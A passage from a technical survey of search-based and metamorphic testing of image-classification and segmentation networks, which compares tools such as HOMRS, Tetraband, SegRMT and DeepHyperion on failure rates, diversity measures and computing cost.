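The quantisation experiment has a better comparison. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on a phone, but this can change some of its answers. The test runs the original network and a version with 16-bit weights on the same images and counts how often they disagree. This is differential testing rather than metamorphic testing. With the same number of test images per source image, TensorFuzz found 17 disagreements and DeepEvolution's swarm algorithms found between 66 and 136. However, TensorFuzz only adds random noise to images, so DeepEvolution's wider choice of transformations could account for much or all of the gap.

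### A fitness based on the output

Ben Braiek later dropped coverage from the tool's fitness function. In his 2022 thesis, he notes the lack of evidence linking structural coverage criteria to the ability to reveal faults. The new fitness function multiplies a validity score, which for images is based on structural similarity, by the difference between the network's outputs for the source image and the follow-up image.

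The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If Q and R are the two lists of class probabilities and M is their average, it is

J(Q, R) = ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Rᵢ ln(Rᵢ/Mᵢ).

Suppose a network with two classes gives a source image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One follow-up image gets 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of about 0.06, and another gets 0.2 and 0.8, a divergence of about 0.28. Only the second changes the label, but the first still scores higher than an image that leaves the output unchanged. The score can therefore show progress before the search finds any failure. It also doesn't depend on which images came earlier, so good vectors keep their scores as the search continues.

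The later tool offers more transformations, including colour changes and erased patches, and discards images with a structural similarity below 0.8. Ben Braiek reports that it averaged a misclassification rate of 41% for image networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It found more failures than TensorFuzz in every case he studied, though this may again be because the two tools use different transformations.

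### HOMRS: a few transformations for many images

DeepEvolution makes many variants of a few source images. Tambon and colleagues instead wanted a handful of transformations that cause failures on many different images. Once a search has found them, a tester can apply them to any new image of the same kind without searching again.

The tool HOMRS joins simple transformations into chains, such as a small rotation followed by a blur and an increase in contrast. A candidate solution is a set of up to five chains, each with up to three steps. HOMRS stores the set as a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf is one chain. Crossover swaps whole chains between two trees. Mutation usually changes the parameters of one step, but sometimes switches the step off or replaces it with a new random one.

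HOMRS gives each set of chains three scores:

- neuron coverage, which should be high
- the similarity of the activation patterns that the source image and its follow-up images produce, which should be low so that the chains don't all test the same thing
- the kill ratio, the share of source images whose label changes under at least one chain, which should be high

It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, instead of adding these scores together. One set of chains dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. NSGA-II first keeps the sets that no other set dominates, known as the Pareto front. When it has to choose among them, it keeps those with few close neighbours, so that the front covers a range of trade-offs. The tester then picks one set from the final front. Tambon and colleagues chose the most balanced one.

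Running every candidate on all the available images would take too long, so HOMRS searches with 10% of them at a time and restarts five times. The first sample is random. After each run, HOMRS applies the resulting chains to all the images and finds the images that make the network most uncertain. It puts some of these images into the next sample, fills the rest of the sample at random, and uses the chains from the last front as the new starting population. A chain that is acceptable on a sample rich in difficult images will probably be acceptable on the other images too.

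### Is the whole transformation valid?

HOMRS uses the network's own uncertainty to judge whether a chain is acceptable. It runs the network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of units switched off (dropout), and averages the outputs to get a measure of certainty from 0 to 1. The network must have been trained with dropout.

Since HOMRS wants to judge a transformation and not single images, it calculates the share of transformed images whose certainty exceeds t, for every value of t. That share must stay above the limit

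C(t) = ½ [(1 − t³) · u(t) + (1 + t³) · l(t)],

where u(t) is the share of ordinary images with a certainty above t, and l(t) is the same share for images of noise. Suppose that at t = 0.9 the shares are 95% for ordinary images and 10% for noise. A plain average would be 52.5%, but C(0.9) is only 21.5%, because t³ gives more weight to the noise when t is high. A chain then passes at this point if at least 21.5% of the transformed images leave the network more than 90% certain.

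Tambon and colleagues found the cubic formula by trial and error. As they intended, adversarial images made from MNIST digits lie above the limit and pictures from unrelated datasets lie below it.

The limit can exclude transformations that produce mostly noise, but like the autoencoder validators, it doesn't ensure that the original label still applies to the transformed image. It may also reject a light fog only because the network handles fog badly.

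### HOMRS against random chains and other tools

Unlike DeepEvolution, HOMRS was compared with a random baseline. Tambon and colleagues ran ten searches and compared them with 30 randomly chosen sets of chains, built from the same six transformations: rotation, translation, scaling, shear, blur and contrast. The networks were a LeNet for MNIST and a VGG network for SVHN. The table shows averages on the images used in the search.

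| Sets of chains | MNIST: coverage | Kill ratio | SVHN: coverage | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMRS | 82.87% | 76.35% | 76.42% | 43.46% |
| Random | 80.87% | 20.55% | 75.61% | 18.47% |

The search more than tripled the kill ratio on MNIST and more than doubled it on SVHN, while coverage barely changed. The gain held on separate test images, where the kill ratios were 78.25% for MNIST and 41.25% for SVHN. These results are some of the clearest evidence for searching among transformations.

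The comparison still favors the search a little. HOMRS scored hundreds of candidate sets before choosing one, whereas each random set was a single guess. A fairer random search would draw just as many sets and keep the best valid one. That set would probably do much better than the average of 20.55%, because the random sets varied widely. It is also easy to cause failures if nobody checks the images. The team had to discard three of the random MNIST sets for breaking the uncertainty limit, and these had the highest kill ratios of the 30.

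Tambon and colleagues then ran HOMRS, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Dola and colleagues' autoencoder-guided tool on the same 500 source images. For HOMRS, the first number is the number of source images with at least one failure, and the number in brackets is the total number of failing follow-up images.

| Tool | MNIST: coverage | Failures | SVHN: coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMRS | 79.85% | 399 (825) | 68.36% | 210 (391) |
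| DLFuzz | 76.10% | 134 | 67.10% | 1,272 |
| DeepXplore | 75.40% | 129 | 61.60% | 291 |
| Dola and colleagues' tool | 74.60% | 94 | 60.30% | 169 |

HOMRS was clearly best on MNIST. On SVHN, DLFuzz found more than three times as many failures, and HOMRS came second only when all its follow-up images were counted. The team suggests that the VGG network is more robust to mild rotations and shifts, and that the narrow parameter ranges limited HOMRS.

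On SVHN, HOMRS took about 18,000 seconds and DLFuzz about 60,000. DLFuzz averaged around 1,100 failures in those timed runs, or about 55 seconds per failure, compared with about 46 for HOMRS. Most of HOMRS's threefold speed advantage therefore disappears when time is measured per failure. But HOMRS can then apply its chains to thousands of new images in seconds. On the full SVHN test set, the chains caused failures on 10,738 source images. Tambon and colleagues conclude that HOMRS beats all the other tools in this setting, although the other tools had only 500 source images.

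The team also checked the other tools' images against its uncertainty limit. Images from DeepXplore and from Dola and colleagues' tool fell below it on both datasets, and those from DLFuzz fell partly below it on MNIST. HOMRS's images stayed above it, but HOMRS had an advantage because its search used the same limit. The autoencoder from Dola and colleagues' tool rejected over 90% of the adversarial MNIST images that Tambon and colleagues consider valid. The two automatic checks give such different results that neither can replace looking at the images.

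### Learning which transformation suits which image

HOMRS applies the same chains to every image. But converting a photograph to greyscale may make a network fail on a colourful bird and have no effect on a white aeroplane. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) describes a tool called Tetraband that learns, as it tests, which transformations cause failures on which images.

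A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A contextual bandit also receives a description of the situation before each choice. For each source image, Tetraband works as follows:

1. Pass the image through a separate, ready-trained network that summarises it as 512 numbers.
2. Use these numbers to predict which of seven transformations is most likely to change the label. Usually choose that one, but sometimes try another to learn more about it.
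3. For a rotation or a shear, let another bandit choose the angle.
4. Run the tested network on the transformed image. The reward is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Adjust the predictions and move on to the next image.

The bandits that choose the angles have a different reward, because larger rotations cause more failures, but those failures are less informative about the network. A failure at 5 degrees earns 10,000 points, and the reward halves with every further 5 degrees. Suppose a rotation by 10 degrees changes the predicted label of 10% of images, and one by 30 degrees changes 40%. The average reward is 5,000 × 0.1 = 500 points at 10 degrees but only 312.5 × 0.4 = 125 at 30 degrees, so the bandit learns to choose the smaller angle.

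Spieker and Gotlieb tested SqueezeNet, a small CNN, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. As a baseline, they first applied every transformation to every image. For four of the ten classes, the table shows the share of images whose label changed.

| Transformation | Aeroplane | Bird | Dog | Horse | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror left to right | 2.9% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
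| Greyscale | 4.7% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| Invert colours | 16.5% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Rotate by 30° | 25.5% | 35.4% | 46.1% | 60.4% | 40.4% |
| Turn upside down | 14.9% | 37.8% | 53.9% | 92.4% | 51.1% |

The most effective transformation depends on the class. Aeroplanes are most sensitive to rotation, dogs to inverted colours, and horses to being upside down. Tetraband learned some of this dependence. For every transformation except rotation, the images it selected caused failures more often than images in general.

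Tetraband found far more failures than random selection did with the same number of test images. It lowered the network's accuracy from 96.6% on the original images to 54.0% on the transformed ones, while choosing transformations at random lowered it to 72.9%. In a second experiment, with an object detector and 5,000 photographs, precision fell from 54.3% to 23.1% with Tetraband and to 36.3% with random choices.

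Spieker and Gotlieb didn't consider the simpler method of turning every image upside down. According to their figures, this changes 51.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels and would have brought accuracy down to about half, slightly lower than Tetraband did. Picking the best of the seven transformations for each class, with rotation and shear fixed at 30 degrees, would raise the average share of changed labels only to about 57%. Tetraband had to learn which transformations work during a single pass through the images, so it couldn't be expected to match either figure. Still, much of its advantage over random choice probably comes from learning that upside-down images cause failures, which a tester could guess and which matters little for most cameras.

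Learning also takes time. On CIFAR-10, Tetraband needed 0.1 seconds per image and random selection needed 0.06, and both produced about 4.5 wrong labels per second. Tetraband is more attractive when the tested network is slow, as with the object detector, where learning added only 0.07 seconds to 0.56. It should also help a team that retests the same network after every update, because it can start from what it learned last time and adjust if the update removed a weakness.

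### SegRMT: damage against visibility

A reward of 0 or 1 is enough for a classifier, but a segmentation network assigns a class to each of thousands of pixels and can get any number of them wrong. Mzoughi and colleagues measure its accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Their tool, SegRMT, uses a genetic algorithm to make the IoU as low as possible while keeping the change to the image faint.

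Mzoughi and colleagues cite *Robustness Assessment of Hyperspectral Image CNNs Using Metamorphic Testing* (Bouchoucha, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2023), which had already combined metamorphic testing with a genetic algorithm to test classifiers. Hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of colour instead of three. SegRMT also takes its minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB from that paper.

SegRMT represents each candidate solution as a chromosome with a variable number of blocks. Each block describes one distortion, with a bit that switches it on or off, its parameters, and the pixels or colour channels it affects. The distortions imitate camera faults, such as blacked-out or whitened regions, dead rows and columns of pixels, noise, and the loss of a whole colour channel.

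The algorithm chooses parents by taking small groups of chromosomes and picking the fittest from each. Crossover exchanges a stretch of blocks between two parents and cuts only between complete blocks, so distortions stay whole. Mutation can add or remove a block, turn one kind of distortion into another, or adjust a single parameter. The population has 50 chromosomes. The search runs for up to 100 generations, carries the best two chromosomes into each new generation, and stops early if the fitness has barely improved for 15 generations.

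The fitness is

F = (1 − IoU) · PSNR / 20 if the PSNR is at least 20 dB, and 0 otherwise.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when the change is fainter. A chromosome that lowers the IoU to 0.10 at 21 dB scores 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, while one that lowers it only to 0.30, but at 30 dB, scores 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05. The formula can therefore give a fainter distortion a higher score than one that causes a much worse failure, even when both are above the quality limit.

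This trade has no upper limit, which is a flaw in the formula. The tested network has an average IoU of 0.794 on unaltered street scenes, so 1 − IoU is already 0.206 before SegRMT changes anything. If the tool changed one colour value of one pixel by 1 in a 2048 × 1024 image, the PSNR would be about 116 dB and the fitness about 1.20. That is higher than the fitness of about 1.12 for SegRMT's actual results, which have an average IoU of 0.064 at 24 dB. The search presumably avoided such tiny changes only because the hand-set parameter ranges rule them out. Measuring the drop in IoU from the source image, or capping the PSNR term, would fix the problem.

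### What SegRMT did to a street-scene network

Mzoughi and colleagues tested DeepLabV3, a segmentation network built on a ResNet-50 CNN, on images from Cityscapes, a collection of 5,000 street photographs from 50 cities. They compared SegRMT with three attacks that use the network's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by one fixed step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in several steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that alters the output.

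They also retrained the network on images from each method and tested every retrained version on the images from all the methods. The table shows the IoU averaged over the classes, with the results before retraining in the top row.

| Retrained on | Unaltered images | SegRMT images | C&W images | FGSM images | PGD images (40 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 6.4% | 21.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
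| SegRMT images | 77.4% | 53.8% | 68.0% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| C&W images | 76.9% | 9.8% | 72.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| FGSM images | 76.8% | 10.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| PGD images (40 steps) | 76.3% | 2.0% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |

Before retraining, SegRMT did the most damage, although its images had the highest PSNR, at 24.0 dB compared with 20.6 to 21.8 dB for the gradient-based attacks. A search without gradients rarely beats attacks that use them. One likely reason is that the attacks limit how much each pixel may change, while SegRMT limits only the average change over the image. At 24 dB, it can turn about 1.6% of an image's pixels from mid-grey to completely black or white.

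The attacks also seem to have been poorly tuned. Each PGD step was 0.08, but the total change couldn't exceed 0.09, so later steps had little room for fine adjustment. This is consistent with 100 steps doing no better than 40. Smaller steps would probably have made PGD stronger.

As with DeepEvolution, the comparison does not include a random search. Dead rows and missing colour channels may be so harmful to this network that random combinations above 20 dB would also lower the IoU to about 10%. In that case, the drop would be due mostly to the choice of distortions and only slightly to the genetic algorithm.

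As evidence that retraining with SegRMT helps, the paper reports that the retrained network scored 53.8% on SegRMT's own kind of image and 68.0% on C&W images, its best result on any of the attacks. The abstract presents the 53.8% as a result on other methods' images, but the detailed results show that this is a mistake.

The network retrained with SegRMT came last of the retrained networks on every kind of gradient attack and first only on SegRMT images and unaltered ones, although Mzoughi and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed the others on all the datasets. It is fairer to say that its gains carried over better to alterations it wasn't trained on. Its IoU on FGSM images rose from 11.3% to 49.5% without any training on gradient attacks, whereas the networks retrained on gradient attacks had an IoU of 10% or less on SegRMT images. This makes sense, because learning to ignore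 faint noise all over an image doesn't prepare a network for a missing row or colour channel.

All these gains may shrink under a new search, because the team appears to have tested the retrained networks on images generated to make the original network fail. A genetic algorithm rerun against a retrained network could look for distortions that still cause errors, and the IoU might then drop well below 53.8%.

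## What limits the variety of the generated images?

A search can only find failures among the images its generator can make. If the generator can only brighten and rotate photographs, the search will never find a picture with an extra cyclist, whatever fitness function it uses.

Papers use "diversity" to mean at least three things: many kinds of transformation, images that differ a lot from each other, and failures with different causes. A test can have one of these without the others. Suppose a tester adds fog at 1,000 strengths to a photograph of a bus, and the network labels 600 of the results "lorry". The test contains one kind of transformation, 1,000 images that look very similar, and 600 failures that probably share a cause.

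### How different are the images?

Some measures of variety depend only on the size of the change to each image. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) uses the standard deviation of that size across the test set. The foggy buses would score high on this measure because the strength of the fog varies. A rotated, a blurred and a darkened image would together score zero if the three changes were equally large.

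Most other measures use a pretrained network to summarise each image as a list of numbers, called its features, and compare the lists. Merabishvili and colleagues average the distance over all pairs of images. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) uses the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose each image has a single feature. Set A has three images with the value 0 and three with the value 10, and set B has six images with the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

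| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Average distance between pairs | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 2.0 |

Set A contains only two distinct values, but the first two measures rank it higher.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn of this weakness in the standard deviation. They prefer geometric diversity,

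G = det(V · Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds the features of one image. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the second image had the features (0, 1), G would be 1, and if the two images were identical, it would be 0. A single duplicate therefore brings the score of a whole set down to zero, and so does having more images than features.

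In experiments with natural images, image sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more distinct faults, while neuron coverage and similar measures showed no such link. This may not hold for generated images, because an unusual one can also be meaningless.

### A map of handwritten fives

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) sort images by properties that people can name, so a developer can see what differs between images and not only how far apart their features are. Three of the researchers looked at MNIST digits and chose boldness, smoothness, rotation and breaks in the line. They then looked for formulas that matched their ratings of these properties. The number of light pixels matched boldness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, but the best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that property.

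Two properties form the axes of a map. The search works as follows:

1. Put the source images in the cells that match their properties.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly bend the lines of its digit.
3. Run the network on the new digit. Its fitness is the network's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative value means a failure.
4. Find the cell for the new digit. Keep the digit if the cell is empty or if its fitness is lower than that of the digit already there.

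The number of cells with a failure measures the variety of the failures. A second measure, sparseness, is the average distance from each failing cell to the failing cell furthest from it. Sparseness depends heavily on extremes, because one failure in a remote corner can raise this distance for every other failing cell.

Starting from images of a 5, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 failures in an hour on the map of rotation and boldness. DLFuzz found 111 and DeepJanus 43. The map used for the comparison had at most 625 cells (25 × 25), so the cells where DeepHyperion found failures contained more than 11 each on average. Its failures still covered over 250 more cells than those of the next best tool.

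The comparison favours DeepHyperion because its search rewards filling exactly these cells. A cell also doesn't identify the cause of a failure, since two equally bold and tilted digits can fail for different reasons. The method also depends on people finding the properties that matter. A street scene has far more of these than a digit, and Zohdinasab and colleagues admit that finding them can be hard for systems with complex inputs.

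According to Guo and colleagues, CIT4DNN divides the latent space of a VAE into regions of equal probability and generates images for combinations of regions. This makes the images differ from one another, but some combinations may not produce a recognisable picture.

### How many different failures?

One weakness in a network can make thousands of images fail, so *CAFD* (2026) calls it highly misleading to compare testing methods by their failure rates. The paper uses a method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues that groups similar failures and treats each group as one fault. The method describes each misclassified image by 512 features plus its true and predicted classes. It then compresses these descriptions and looks for dense clusters. The table shows the results for errors on ordinary training and test images.

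| Dataset | Network | Errors | Clusters | Errors per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| Fashion MNIST | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer CNN | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |

LeNet-1 made almost four times as many errors as the 12-layer CNN, but they fell into fewer clusters.

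To check that a cluster has a single cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. *CAFD* reports that the results support a single cause. But we would expect some improvement anyway, because the test images closely resemble the added ones. The method also discards errors that fit no cluster, between 56 and 213 test images per network. Some of these may be the most unusual failures, so the number of clusters is best read as a minimum.

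The number also depends on the settings. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), a cluster separation score (maximum 1) fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when a different method compressed the features. The data were Android apps, but image features go through the same kind of compression.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) merges failures with sufficiently similar activations into clusters. TensorFuzz's failures formed 5,910 clusters at a similarity threshold of 0.95 and 6,590 at 0.99. The ranking of the tools stayed the same, so these counts can be useful for comparing tools under identical settings. They are less useful for counting weaknesses, because the method never merges failures from different source inputs. A weakness that affects 500 sources would count at least 500 times. The LATTE paper uses a simpler measure, the number of different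 wrong labels that each source image produces.

### From 5 combinations to 986,410

Three things restrict generators that use formulas: a fixed list of transformations, hand-set ranges, and rules about what may be combined. The rules look like the most severe restriction. DeepEvolution applies five pixel changes and then at most one of four geometric ones, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 possible structures. If the tool could use any subset of these nine changes, there would be 2⁹ = 512. If it could also choose the order, there would be

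9!/9! + 9!/8! + … + 9!/0! = 986,410.

These figures overstate how much the rule reduces variety. A brightness change of zero has the same effect as leaving brightness out. If the ranges include such neutral settings, DeepEvolution can already produce 2⁵ × 5 = 160 of the 512 subsets.

Applying the same kinds of transformation in a different order often adds no variety. Brightening a pixel p by β and then raising the contrast by a factor α gives α(p + β) = αp + αβ, which is the same as raising the contrast first and then brightening by αβ, as long as no value reaches the maximum. Similarly, any sequence of translations, rotations, scalings and shears is equivalent to a single affine transformation with six parameters, apart from rounding and the loss of any parts of the image that leave the frame.

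DeepEvolution has its rule because many of the remaining combinations give meaningless images. HOMRS, which uses chains, is less strict. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) instead applies several geometric changes at once to make underwater pictures more realistic. That seems reasonable for a robot whose camera can tilt and drift at the same time, so the right rule probably depends on the camera.

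### What can a trained generator vary?

A trained generator has no written list of transformations. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) examined which changes a generator can make, because their tool, GCert, tries to prove that a network gives an image the same label under those changes.

Yuan, Wang and Su start from the matrix J, which records how much each pixel changes when a number in the latent code changes slightly. Many directions in the latent space have no visible effect. To remove them, they split JᵀJ into a simpler matrix and noise. The rank of the simpler matrix is the number of independent changes that can be made to the image.

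A generator trained on CIFAR-10 was found to have only about 2 to 4 changes that affect the content of the whole image, while one trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits, had about 35. Each change is continuous, so even two can produce endless images, but these would differ in only two respects. The number of adjustable values in a generator, such as the 9,088 channels of DETECT's StyleGAN, is therefore a poor guide to its variety.

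Yuan, Wang and Su attribute the gap to resolution, since the portraits are 256 × 256 pixels and the CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32. That is plausible, but the two generators also differed in design and subject matter. Training one design on the same portraits at both sizes would show how much resolution matters.

They then tested the effect of the training data directly. They drew a square, applied geometric changes of known sizes to it, and trained a generator on the resulting images. The generator could change only the properties that varied in those images, and only within the range they covered, but it could produce values between the ones it was trained on. If the training squares were rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, for example, it should be able to produce a rotation of 20 degrees but not 45.

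Training the generator on the same pictures as the CNN seriously limits testing, because both will lack the same conditions, and the CNN is most likely to fail in those conditions. Yuan, Wang and Su report that a few dozen images are enough to add a new change, but someone must first think of it. They also need a separate generator for each change of style, such as rain.

Diffusion models trained on very large collections have fewer gaps, and DILLEMA uses text prompts instead of the fixed list, but the model still can't generate what it never learned. Weissl and colleagues add that a ControlNet is limited by the paired pictures and maps used to train it.

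### More source images, or more of the same?

The source images limit the variety of the generated images because each follow-up image keeps much of its source image. For example, a hundred altered copies of an image of an empty road contain no pedestrians unless the generator can add them.

When Ben Braiek and Khomh tested DeepEvolution with 100 MNIST source images instead of 50, the number of errors found by its whale algorithm rose from 1,702 to 3,601. The number of errors per source image barely changed, from 34 to 36, and neuron coverage rose only from 94.55% to 95.91%. The experiment doesn't show whether the added images exposed any new weakness.

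Choosing sources that differ from each other should help more than adding them at random. DeepHyperion does this by selecting images that lie far apart on its map. But in the MNIST experiment it kept 800 of 900 candidates, all of them images of the digit 5, so the selection can't have made much difference.

HyNeA generates its own starting pictures, so their variety depends entirely on the diffusion model.

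### Variety against validity

The further a generator moves from typical images, the more varied its output and the greater the risk that the label no longer applies. Truncation, which pulls StyleGAN codes towards their average, makes this trade explicit, because the difference between any two codes shrinks by the same factor:

w₁′ − w₂′ = ψ(w₁ − w₂).

At ψ = 0.6, all pairs of codes are 40% closer together, but the images lose less variety than that. In Merabishvili and colleagues' experiments, the average distance between valid failures fell by only 22% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and people accepted more of the images.

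Some settings improve both distance and acceptance rate. On MNIST, ψ = 0.9 gave a distance of 0.224 and an acceptance rate of 48%, compared with 0.194 and 44% without truncation. Each setting produced only 11 or 12 valid images, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that a generator's default setting may not be the best compromise.

### Do newer methods produce more variety?

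More transformations have become available since 2017, but the images and the failures may not be more varied as a result. De Silva and colleagues measured failures, realism and the effect on the model's features for their 50 techniques, but not how much the resulting images differ from each other. Their GAN-based techniques produced some of the least realistic images.

Weissl and colleagues did measure variety, using the average variance of image features. The table shows their results for the CNNs they tested.

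| Task | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (WideResNet-50) | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet (EfficientNetV2) | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| Face attributes (ResNet50) | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| Driving scenes (YOLOv8) | 0.094 | – | 0.102 |

HyNeA's images were the most varied except on driving scenes, but HyNeA changes its starting images less than the other tools do, so most of this variety was probably already in the starting images. On ImageNet, the three tools used different image generators. On driving scenes, where HyNeA and GIFTbench used the same diffusion model and prompts, HyNeA's advantage disappeared. The results are therefore better evidence that newer generators increase variety than that HyNeA's search method does.

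Adaptive truncation, also from 2026, made the valid failures more varied on MNIST and less varied on Fashion MNIST than they were with no truncation, and it changed almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Neither study grouped its failures by cause, so even where the images became more varied, they may have exposed the same weaknesses as before.

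## What does the search cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

A search like DeepEvolution's, with ten candidates per round, ten rounds and five images per candidate, makes 50,000 follow-up images if it runs separately for each of 100 source images. The tested network must process each of them once, which takes 50,000 queries. For N follow-up images, the total time is

C = F + N · (t_gen + t_net + t_guide + t_valid).

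F is the time taken by one-time preparation, such as training a generator. The other terms are the average times needed to generate an image, run the network on it, compute the score that guides the search, and check that the image is valid.

### Where the time goes

When formulas are used to change the images, the time this takes relative to running the tested network depends on the network's size. Arif and colleagues found that changing an image took 9% as long as running the network on it for a large CIFAR-10 network, and 20% as long for a driving-scene detector. It took 2.3 times as long for a traffic-sign network and 77 times as long for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, because LeNet-5 is so small.

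For trained generators, Maryam and colleagues measured the time per image. The last column applies their figures to the 50,000 images.

| Dataset | Generator | Time per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 2.5 ms | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 1.7 ms | 1.4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 1,903 ms | 26 hours |
| ImageNet | Autoencoder | 11.9 ms | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | GAN | 20.7 ms | 17 minutes |
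| ImageNet | Diffusion | 1,946 ms | 27 hours |

VGG-19 took 5.9 milliseconds per image on the laptop that Pei and colleagues used, or about five minutes for 50,000 queries. Generating the images with an autoencoder or a GAN therefore takes about as long as running the network. With a diffusion model, almost all the time goes into generating images, so a faster network would not noticeably shorten the search.

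Including preparation time can reverse this order. Training the ImageNet GAN took 21,600 minutes (15 days), while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took 30 minutes, though only for the classes in the experiment. A tester without a trained GAN would therefore finish a single 50,000-image search on one of those classes much sooner with diffusion.

The guidance score takes almost no extra time to compute if it uses only the network's output, which the query has already produced. Coverage measures can take far longer, as FuzzInsight's timings showed.

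Validity checks vary just as much in how much computation they need. Structural similarity needs only simple arithmetic, but HOMRS's uncertainty check runs the tested network many times on each image. At 20 runs per image, checking 50,000 images would take a million runs. A check that rejects many images also adds to the generation time, because those images have to be replaced. In the driving experiments by Baresi and colleagues, instruction editing took 895 milliseconds per image, but about 48% of the images failed the automatic check, which works out to 1.7 seconds per accepted image.

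The fast network trained to imitate the diffusion model took 12.3 milliseconds per image. A simulated drive of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes with no image changes. The best diffusion method increased that time by 470%, and the fast network by only 2%, not counting the time to train it. The steering network being tested took only 1.2 of the 471 milliseconds in each step, and the simulator, communication and logging took the rest. In such a setting, the number of queries is a poor measure of running time, and reducing t_net would save almost no time.

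### Fewer rounds can take longer

Maryam and colleagues call diffusion the most efficient generator on CIFAR-10 because its searches needed the fewest rounds to find a failure. Each round makes 25 images, so their figures can also be used to estimate generating time. In the table, a usable failure is one that two people accepted as valid and that kept its label. The figures are for the larger of the two step sizes.

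| Generator | Rounds per failure | Generating time per failure | Failures per usable failure | Generating time per usable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 19.5 | 1.2 seconds | 9.8 | 12 seconds |
| GAN | 25.8 | 1.1 seconds | 13.8 | 15 seconds |
| Diffusion | 14.2 | 11 minutes | 2.4 | 26 minutes |

The diffusion model took about 100 times as much computing time as the GAN for each usable failure. But people had to look at almost 14 of the GAN's failures to find a usable one, and only 2.4 of the diffusion model's. If two people each spend ten seconds on an image, they spend a combined 4.6 minutes per usable failure with the GAN and less than one minute with the diffusion model. Whether saving nearly four minutes of human work justifies 26 minutes of computing depends on the tester's budget.

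Taking a larger first step is an easy way to shorten such searches. On CIFAR-10, a first step ten times as large cut the average number of rounds from 86 to 14 for diffusion and from 140 to 26 for the GAN, and the number of usable failures rose slightly. On SVHN, however, diffusion produced more usable failures with the smaller step.

### Starting again for every image

In the 50,000-query example, each source image needs 500 queries, and the results for one image do not help with the next. Testing 10,000 source images would take five million queries. VGG-19 could process these in about eight hours, but a diffusion model would need almost four months to make the images.

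A reusable set of transformations like HOMRS's avoids a new search for each image. With a set of five chains, each further source image needs only five follow-up images. For S source images, the total number of follow-up images is 500 · S with a separate search for each image, and 5 · S plus a fixed number for the initial search with a reusable set.

The fixed search time can be long, so the reusable set saves time only if the tester has enough images. The timings that Tambon and colleagues report suggest that HOMRS becomes faster than DLFuzz after about 150 source images, since DLFuzz takes about 120 seconds for each. HOMRS is fast partly because it applies one chain to a whole batch of images at once, which suits graphics processors.

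Reusing chains reduces the amount of searching, but a chain that works on many images may miss a weakness that only a few images expose. A sensible compromise would be to apply the reusable set to every image and search separately only for images on which it exposes no weakness.

### ASAP: testing fewer strengths of one change

A tester may want to know how strong a change can get before the network becomes unreliable. In *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2020), Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues defined robustness to a change as the share of its strengths at which accuracy stays at or above a threshold Θ. They tested a CNN that looks for breast cancer in images of tissue. They applied eight changes, each at 40 strengths, to 66,931 test images, which produced about 21 million altered images. With Θ at 80%, the network's robustness was 100%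 for rotation but 17% for brightness.

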